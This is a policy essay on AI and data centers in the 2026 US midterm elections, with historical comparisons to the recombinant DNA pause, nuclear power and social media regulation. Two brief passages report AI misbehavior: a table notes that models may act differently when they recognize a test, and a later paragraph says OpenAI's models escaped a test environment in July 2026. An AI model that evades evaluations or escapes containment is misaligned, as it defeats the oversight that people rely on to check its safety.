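Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads against data centers or technology companies, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline". Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals in Texas and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had himself become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

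*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public instructions to super PACs in almost half of the key races. The committee wanted ads attacking Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. Republicans used the issue too, and a super PAC that Trump supported attacked Democrats for their links to data centers.

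Spending this much suggests that campaigns thought voters cared about data centers, but it doesn't show that the message worked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centers did worse than those who did not. Reason argues that Democrats could no longer stand out on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

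Some evidence on the other side is just as weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records favorable to AI. But the article does not give the number of Republicans with similar records who kept their seats. The national swing against the party also distorts this comparison, as it does the super PACs' results.

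### Why polls gave answers from under 1 percent to 57 percent

Before the election, industry groups pointed to polls in which almost nobody named AI as their top issue. Afterward, people who thought data centers had mattered could cite an exit poll in which a majority called data centers important. Both results can be right because the pollsters asked different questions. The table uses figures from Hashim and colleagues, Lundry, Reason, and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

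| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena | Name the most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers |
| Cygnal | Choose what drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Choose the most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC, before the election | Choose the most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
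| TrueDot.ai | Choose the most important issue for their vote | 3% chose data centers |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate the issue's importance | About 25% said crucial |
| NBC exit poll | Rate the issue's importance | 56% said crucial or major |

In the first five polls, each voter can pick only one issue, so someone who cares a lot about data centers but slightly more about grocery prices isn't counted for data centers. In the last two, voters can call every issue important, and many do. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent considered government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran, 73 percent for immigration enforcement, and 56 percent for AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

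The AP and NBC figures differ mostly because the NBC figure combines two answers. In the NBC poll, 23 percent said AI and data centers were crucial and 33 percent said they were a major factor. The share who said "crucial" was nearly the same in both polls.

TrueDot.ai tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason to be careful with its choice of questions, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference almost certainly comes from the wording. The first version assumes some influence and asks only how much, so it is harder to answer "none" than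 in the second.

The same concern can also fall under different issues depending on the question. A voter who blames a data center for an expensive electric bill might say "cost of living" when asked for a top issue, then call data centers a major factor when asked about them specifically. Higher bills were the most common worry about data centers in the TrueDot survey, at 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI. Data centers therefore probably mattered more than the under-0.5 percent figure suggests, but less than the 56 percent figure suggests.

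Neither kind of question shows how many people changed their vote. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Data centers seem to have added to voters' anger about prices and corruption, which was already helping Democrats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, and the polls support this.

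### Why support for safety rules moved few votes

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Respondents to Cygnal's poll included AI, health insurance and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, but only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote.

Broad support for a policy can have little effect on a general election if few voters would switch candidates over it. Suppose 80 percent of 100,000 voters favor a testing rule, but only 500 care enough to switch. If all 500 move in the same direction, the margin changes by 1,000 votes, or one percentage point. In a referendum on the rule, the same voters would pass it easily. This is largely why data centers mattered much more as an issue on local ballots than in polls about congressional races.

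Voters also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI safety. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A voter who wanted stricter testing could not go by party and would have had to look up where two candidates stood on testing, which they might never have discussed.

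Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, argues that a small number of voters who care intensely about an issue can still matter. Some elections are decided by one percentage point, and people who vote on abortion or guns have influenced both parties without being a majority. But organizations have spent decades telling those voters which candidates to support. Supporters of frontier AI rules have money and a few campaign groups, but there is much less evidence that voters would follow them. At least one campaign was willing to look for such voters, with an ad in Montana that featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning about human extinction.

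### What the Democratic victory changes

The election will probably affect data centers first. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on them. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

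Frontier AI rules still depend heavily on Trump because he can veto bills. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

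Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who kept him close to the AI industry. That is possible, but in September Trump called the case for slowing AI a conspiracy, and he then chose a voluntary accord. Republicans in Congress have more reason to break with him now, though many of those who kept their seats represent districts where he is still popular.

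Democrats also disagree about what they want. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several overlapping camps:

- Progressives around Bernie Sanders favor moratoriums, worker protections and new taxes.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements in which data center developers provide benefits to the community, and pacing advanced AI instead of banning it.
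- Some members want to start with what most people accept, such as national disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children.
- Others have adopted the AI safety groups' program of independent audits and limits on chip exports.

An unnamed Democratic insider told Irwin and colleagues that there was "no plan", only "various tribes warring in the dark". The next election may make it harder for the party to choose frontier safety. Irwin and colleagues argue that Democrats need AI policies that voters can feel in their daily lives before 2028. Voters would feel a lower electric bill but not a successful testing rule. They would at least see hearings, and Representative Greg Casar had already promised to bring AI executives before Congress if Democrats won the House.

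### Leicht's case against seeking attention

Some AI safety advocates welcome this public attention because they expect it to produce better policy. In *Seductive Salience*, written before the election, Anton Leicht argues that it often makes policy worse. AI affects people in complicated ways, so voters will not see its effects clearly. Politicians will connect AI to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate power, unemployment or child safety. Support for AI rules will then rise and fall with public concern about those issues, even if the danger from the models has not changed.

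Data centers fit his prediction well. The public became angry about AI largely because of electricity prices, and the most popular remedy was to keep data centers out of town. If power bills fall in 2027, some of the pressure could disappear while models become more dangerous.

Leicht accepts that large reforms, such as redistributing income after widespread job losses, cannot pass without public attention. He also thinks a loose coalition can block a bad proposal without agreeing on an alternative, as musicians, child-safety groups and populists did with the moratorium on state AI laws. But he thinks frontier safety needs precise rules, and that a badly written one could do more harm than good. For example, he worries that heavy-handed limits would push AI companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less control over them. He calls the AI bill by Sanders and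 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez an "ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He advises advocates to work out compromises on frontier AI quietly, and to prepare good proposals for subjects that will become popular anyway.

Leicht acknowledges the obvious objection that AI companies have little reason to compromise when the public isn't paying attention. If so, frontier rules need a mass constituency, or at least enough committed voters to make opposing them risky. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Trump's rejection of the pacing proposal give this objection some support, since neither proposal had one.

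Leicht answers that the threat of a public backlash may persuade companies to settle early. This is plausible after November, since companies now face a hostile Congress and voters who reject their data centers. But the threat works only because other people made voters care about the issue, so his strategy partly depends on the campaigning he warns against. He also admits that he is troubled by the democratic objection that his approach delays the public's say. He thinks elected officials should have a chance to produce a policy before voters judge it.

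His warning is more convincing about what a law will contain than about whether it will pass. Attention helped defeat the moratorium and has made Democrats more willing to regulate, but it has not produced agreement on a testing standard. Advocates could follow his advice on drafting and still let frontier AI be a campaign issue. They would need a finished bill ready when the issue gets attention, and legislators willing to reject a more popular remedy that does not address the same danger.

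### What a data center ban and a testing rule would each do

Nobody has directly compared how these two policies affect frontier risk, but they work very differently. A ban limits where companies can put computers, while a testing rule requires a developer to find out what a model can do and, if the rule is strict, to withhold it until the safeguards work.

| | Data center ban | Model-testing rule |
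|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use | Must pass tests if the law covers them |
| New models | Arrive more slowly if the ban blocks enough capacity | Cannot go on sale if they fail, under a strict rule |
| What officials learn | Nothing about a model's dangers | Test results |
| How it can fail | Companies build elsewhere or get more from existing chips | Tests miss a danger, or a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
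| Local bills, water and noise | May prevent new problems | No effect |

A data center ban in one town has almost no effect on frontier risk, because the developer can build in the next county. Widespread bans could matter more. Suppose companies have 100 units of computing capacity and plan to add another 100 within a year. If moratoriums stop 45 percent of the new capacity, the companies end the year with 155 units instead of 200. This could delay some models and give researchers more time. But companies might cut safety research or customer services before they cut back on training their next model. They could also build abroad, where American officials would have less control.

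A testing rule targets the danger itself, but it covers only what the tests can detect. If it applies only right before release, it would also miss incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Supporters could extend it to internal use and require outside evaluators, but this would increase opposition from companies.

The two policies can coexist, since a town has good reasons unrelated to frontier AI to refuse a data center. States could connect them by offering tax breaks for large data centers only if the owner or its main customers accept outside safety tests. The industry's need for land and power would give states leverage over its models, though a company could still build in a state that doesn't require the tests.

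## Gene splicing and nuclear power before social media

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped part of the genetic research at Harvard and MIT 29 days after a newspaper story about it. This happened without social media, whereas the towns that voted against data centers in 2026 could organize on Facebook. Scares from before social media help show how much of AI politics depends on it. Gene splicing and nuclear power are useful comparisons because experts disagreed about how dangerous each was when governments had to decide what to do.

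### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, her instructor on a summer course, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

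Berg led the committee that replied. In July 1974 its *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee admitted that its concern was "based on judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause was narrow, and the committee also called for an international meeting early the next year, when scientists would reconsider it. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

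About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, reconstructed the meeting from its tapes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The scientists argued for three days about which gene-splicing experiments were dangerous. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their laboratory rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree among themselves. The next morning they voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the call for a pause.

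An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others both a physical containment level (P) and a biological containment level (EK, after the K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*).

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating fine sprays |
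| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with about 1 bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

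If a technician spilled 10 billion EK2 bacteria, about 100 would probably survive. Biological containment therefore still gave some protection when physical containment failed.

### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and their leaders already met at the same conferences. A scientist who broke the pause would have struggled to benefit from it, because scientists earn credit by publishing, which would have revealed the violation. Most American researchers also depended on federal grants, mainly from NIH and the National Science Foundation, so they had good reason to follow the rules NIH was about to write. The people who asked for the pause were leaders of the field, and they stopped their own experiments too.

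Little money was at stake yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that nobody had found a practical use for the new techniques. But some people already expected one. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and Herbert Boyer, another signer of the call. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the application embarrassed Stanford scientists, who were telling colleagues to go slowly while their university sought to patent the technique. Boyer cofounded the company Genentech in April 1976.

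Scientists became less careful as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the mistake in February but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest requirements by building an artificial insulin gene, since the rules were mainly about unknown fragments of natural DNA.

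The pause lasted only about seven months. It might well have failed if scientists had proposed it three years later, when several teams were competing to make a valuable drug.

### What Asilomar left out

The organizers limited the meeting to the risk of accidents. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of gene splicing. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not invite him. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. Other members argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone, and they asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

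Sixteen journalists attended, but they had to agree not to publish anything until the meeting ended. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private".

The organizers could argue that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants only just agreed on laboratory safety in three and a half days, and probably would not have settled the ethics of altering humans as well. This justifies the guest list less well, because people without a stake in the research could have helped judge how much risk was acceptable. Omitting weapons was also a serious flaw. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the threat of weapons one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then building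 a secret weapons program that later used genetic engineering.

### The Cambridge dispute

The scientists hoped that Asilomar would reassure the public. Fredrickson recalls that the first reports were mostly respectful, but Time's *Doomsday* described newspapers that had paid the subject little attention and then "erupted with scare headlines". Kennedy held hearings two months after the conference. News editors could evidently make a technical subject frightening without social media algorithms.

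The dispute in Cambridge began with a building permit. Harvard wanted to renovate space for a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. On June 8, 1976, the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, put the dispute on its cover. A secretary showed the article to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had built much of his career on fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for June 23, the day NIH released its guidelines. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said.

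On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) says the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, and objects that the work still allowed might be just as dangerous. The council also appointed a board of residents, none of them active researchers, to study the hazards.

The board recommended letting the research resume under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers. In February 1977 the council rejected Mayor Vellucci's proposed ban and adopted the board's approach. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous, with even Vellucci in favor. The ordinance banned P4 work but allowed P3. Alarm had brought the issue to the council, but the six-month delay gave residents time to learn about it before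 the council wrote a permanent rule.

Local rules did not drive the industry away. Scheffler (2025) found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city had already had its fight over gene splicing, while neighboring towns might start one at any time. Biogen also helped revive the ordinance, which the city had repealed by accident in 1978. The company mostly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so its choice does not prove that regulation attracts business, but it does suggest that companies may prefer a strict rule they understand to having no rule and facing public anger. In 1982 Vellucci, newly interested in tax revenue and jobs, privately told the head of another company, Genetics Institute, that he wanted both but would "roast" him in public.

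### Why Congress never passed a law

The NIH guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, but not private companies. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on gene splicing between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Kennedy's bill was among the strictest. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opposed the bill, reports that it would have created a national commission with a majority of non-biologists, required licenses for laboratories, and fined violators up to $10,000 a day.

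The dispute was over who would enforce the safety standards and whether towns could add their own. In a House subcommittee memo titled *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman wrote that nobody involved had ever proposed standards other than the NIH guidelines. Universities lobbied hard for preemption, as AI companies have done since 2025, and environmental groups lobbied against it. Harvard's lobbyists drafted their own bill, and a congressional aide called the House version "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*.

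While members argued, scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Some of the people who had raised the alarm then lobbied against the strictest bills, as Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Kennedy put off his bill in September 1977. The House bill died partly because the chairmen of the committee and its subcommittee disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Zimmerman then helped draft a two-year interim bill that would have covered private laboratories, but Congress did not pass that either. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after biologists lobbied him.

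NIH loosened the guidelines in January 1979, then loosened them much faster in the early 1980s. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the field by two or three years at most. Walters served on the NIH committee, so he may be generous to it, but he also criticizes the 1976 guidelines for lacking a clear procedure for revision. The guidelines restricted some of the experiments that could have shown whether the restrictions were necessary, which is the problem Gans described with learning through use.

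The strict rules may explain why no accident happened under them, so the years after 1979 are better evidence of the danger. Scientists then did far more gene-splicing research under looser rules and still caused no known epidemic. The early fears therefore seem exaggerated, although nobody could have known that in 1974. Acting early did relatively little harm because NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress.

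### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The US government licensed and inspected commercial reactors from the start, but it gave the job to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to a similar dual role for NIH, which would both fund and regulate gene splicing.

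States also acted before any major accident. In June 1976 California's governor signed a law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Days later, voters rejected a much stricter measure by about two to one. The law had given worried voters a milder alternative. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, ruling that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety but that a state could refuse new plants for economic reasons.

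By then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. They had ordered about 40 in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew much more slowly afterward, so utilities needed fewer new plants. Construction costs had been rising too. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose by 187 percent, after adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest, among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before 1979. Tighter safety and environmental rules probably explain part of the rise, so regulation may have hurt the industry before the accident did.

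### What the accident changed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the two million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But officials gave confusing advice, and about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. Within six weeks of the accident, at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington.

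President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. It learned that the same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that operators there had made a similar mistake. The Ohio reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer had written a warning, but it never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. This history is one of the best arguments for requiring AI companies to report incidents that injure nobody, which California's current law mostly does not do.

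The regulators issued no new operating licenses for almost a year. They then required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans, while the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons from accidents. The evacuation rule gave local politicians new power. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant, saying nobody could evacuate the area safely. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion but never operated it commercially.

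The accident therefore explains these safety rules and some of the later delays much better than it explains the collapse in orders. It may have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, but low demand and interest rates close to 20 percent would have made one difficult anyway. Utilities still finished dozens of reactors they had already started, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11 percent in 1979 to 19 percent in 1990.

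### Germany in March 2011

In 2002 Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a nuclear phase-out law that would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, although most voters opposed this and large crowds protested.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The next day about 60,000 Germans formed a human chain from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart, the capital of the state of Baden-Württemberg. They had planned the protest before the earthquake. On March 14 Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and a day later the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for that period. An eighth was already out of service.

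Baden-Württemberg voted on March 27. Merkel's party had governed the state since 1953, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of nuclear power who had just bought a large stake in a nuclear utility for the state. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent and formed a government with the Social Democrats that had a majority of only four seats. Fukushima probably decided a result that close. But the race was already tight before the accident, and the Greens had polled above 24 percent the previous autumn during protests over a new railway station.

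The evidence that the election influenced the suspension is unusually direct. Leaked minutes of a March 14 meeting with industry recorded the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, saying that the coming state elections had put pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. He said he had been misquoted. But the elections cannot explain everything, because Merkel made the exit permanent after they were over. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine by 2022. The government's reactor safety experts had found in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, so the decision did not follow from a newly discovered defect.

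Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002. The Fukushima accident led the government to restore the old deadline and close eight reactors at once, and conservative leaders, who had been the phase-out's main opponents, stopped opposing it. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce.

### Whether the exit was a mistake

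In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which an earlier version of the study put at about 1,100 a year. The extra coal also released more carbon dioxide.

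A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify that cost. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years in total, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. Suppose such an accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, more than twice what Japan's government estimated for Fukushima in 2016. The expected yearly cost of keeping ten reactors open, about the number Germany had closed by the end of 2017, would then be

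10 × (2 / 14,500) × €500 billion ≈ €0.7 billion

The risk or the damage would have to be more than four times as high to match even the lower estimate of €3 billion.

Supporters of the exit reply that two accidents are a very small sample, and that people may reasonably pay more than the average expected loss to avoid a catastrophe that could make a region uninhabitable. They also note that the calculation leaves out the waste from further operation, and that some of Germany's extra emissions may have forced cuts elsewhere, because the total number of carbon dioxide permits for European power plants is capped. Renewable power more than doubled between 2010 and 2023 while coal power roughly halved, and supporters argue that the promise to leave nuclear power helped win support for building wind and solar.

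The permit argument is reasonable for carbon dioxide but does not apply to the soot that people breathed. Renewables grew, but the new wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. The evidence suggests that Germany closed its reactors too early. The 2002 law is responsible for part of the harm, though, since several of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway.

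### How much depended on the feed

The older scares moved officials about as fast as a recent scandal that began on X.

| Event | First formal action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story on Harvard's laboratory, June 8, 1976 | Moratorium in Cambridge, July 7 | 29 days |
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | Presidential commission, April 11 | 14 days |
| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Merkel suspends the extension, March 14 | 3 days |
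| Grok's sexual images, late December 2025 | Ofcom opens an investigation of X, January 12 | 2 to 3 weeks |

These events differ too much for the table to measure the effect of social media, but it shows that a frightening event can produce a quick response without engagement ranking. Politicians could learn what worried voters from front pages and the evening news, and an approaching vote gave them a reason to hurry. The German case is weaker evidence than the American ones because Facebook was already ranking posts in 2011. But the German antinuclear movement dated from the 1970s, and television showed Fukushima's reactor buildings exploding.

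Social media may matter more for problems that produce no such pictures. A newspaper cover story brought Harvard's laboratory to the mayor's attention. Today, one of the biologists who objected could post about it and reach thousands of people directly. Social media could also hold public attention on an issue for longer, or turn it into a party dispute before a citizens' board has time to study it. The Cambridge board had several months of relative calm, which an AI committee might not get.

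Acting early is different from overreacting. NIH acted on gene splicing before anyone had been hurt and loosened its rules as evidence arrived. Germany acted on nuclear power after an accident abroad, and its decision was very hard to reverse because a reactor loses its staff and equipment soon after it closes. A government can therefore overreact even after waiting for a disaster, and the pressure to do so may be greatest when an election is days away.

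### Where the comparisons with frontier AI fail

The 1974 pause worked under conditions that don't hold for frontier AI. The scientists shared a public funder and had almost nothing to sell, while frontier AI companies depend on investors and compete for customers. Berg's committee also stopped its own work, whereas most people who signed the 2023 pause letter were asking others to stop. The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI is closer to the 1974 pause in this respect, since it came from the head of a company that could delay its own models. Unlike NIH, however, he could not cut off a rival's funding.

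Each year of uneventful research also made gene splicing look safer, because a weakened *E. coli* strain stays weak. The danger from AI grows as developers release more capable models every few months, so a safe year with one model is much weaker evidence that the next is safe. AI is also harder to contain than bacteria, which do not search for a way out of the laboratory. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026.

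Nuclear power differs from AI mainly because a reactor is a huge object that takes years to build and cannot move. A regulator knows where each reactor is and can order it to shut down, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Reactors also have an operating record that can be used to roughly estimate the risk of an accident. If someone tried a calculation like the one for Germany for loss of control over AI, the result would depend almost entirely on the risk they assumed.

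Slowing frontier AI would also have different consequences from closing nuclear plants. When Germany closed its reactors, other plants had to supply the electricity, and researchers could count the deaths from burning more coal. Slowing frontier AI would leave existing models in use, and the main loss would be the delay of medicines, software and other benefits. That loss could be large, but it is much harder to measure. A slowdown would also be easier to reverse than a reactor closure if the companies kept their staff and computers, so overreacting with a short pause would do less harm than overreacting with a long one.

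## Two decades of trying to regulate social media

American politicians who argue about AI often bring up social media, usually as a mistake they don't want to repeat, and rarely mention gene splicing or nuclear power. According to Semafor, leaders of both parties are nearly unanimous that corporate power kept Congress from turning public anger at the platforms into rules. As early as July 2006, the House voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies block sites such as MySpace. The Senate never voted on that bill, and twenty years later Congress still had not passed a general law on how social media companies must protect their users.

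### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, which did not screen posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it lets a website remove objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable.

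If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbor of a crime, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. Most courts have applied the same protection when a platform's ranking system recommended the post. This protection does not cover federal criminal charges, copyright claims or anything a company writes itself, so it may not shield AI companies from lawsuits over what their chatbots write. The Supreme Court has not decided this question.

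Repealing Section 230 would do less to make platforms remove harmful posts than politicians often suggest. The First Amendment protects a lot of false and offensive speech, so many lawsuits would still fail.

### Three bursts of attention

After the 2016 election, Facebook told Congress that posts from a Russian propaganda group might have reached 126 million Americans. Senators from both parties proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political ads. Facebook endorsed the bill and set up its own public ad archive, but Congress never passed the bill.

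In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Most were included only because a friend had taken a personality quiz. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for two days that April, but it passed no general privacy law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to fine Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement.

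Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 led to a more specific proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The documents included Facebook's own research, in which about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Senators questioned Haugen and Instagram's chief executive, and Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal then introduced KOSA in February 2022 (Verge article reproduced on techyes.pages.dev, 2024).

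Congress did pass a few narrow laws. A 2018 law removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly help sex traffickers, a 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 addressed intimate images posted without consent.

### Why Congress could not agree

The parties wanted opposite remedies because many Democrats thought platforms removed too little false and hateful material, while many Republicans thought they removed too much conservative speech. Their shared attacks on Section 230 hid this disagreement. Joe Biden called for revoking it in January 2020. That December, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

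Either remedy would also have faced constitutional challenges. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are often protected speech. The ruling makes it hard for a government to order a company to promote or remove lawful opinions, but leaves more room for rules on privacy or disclosure.

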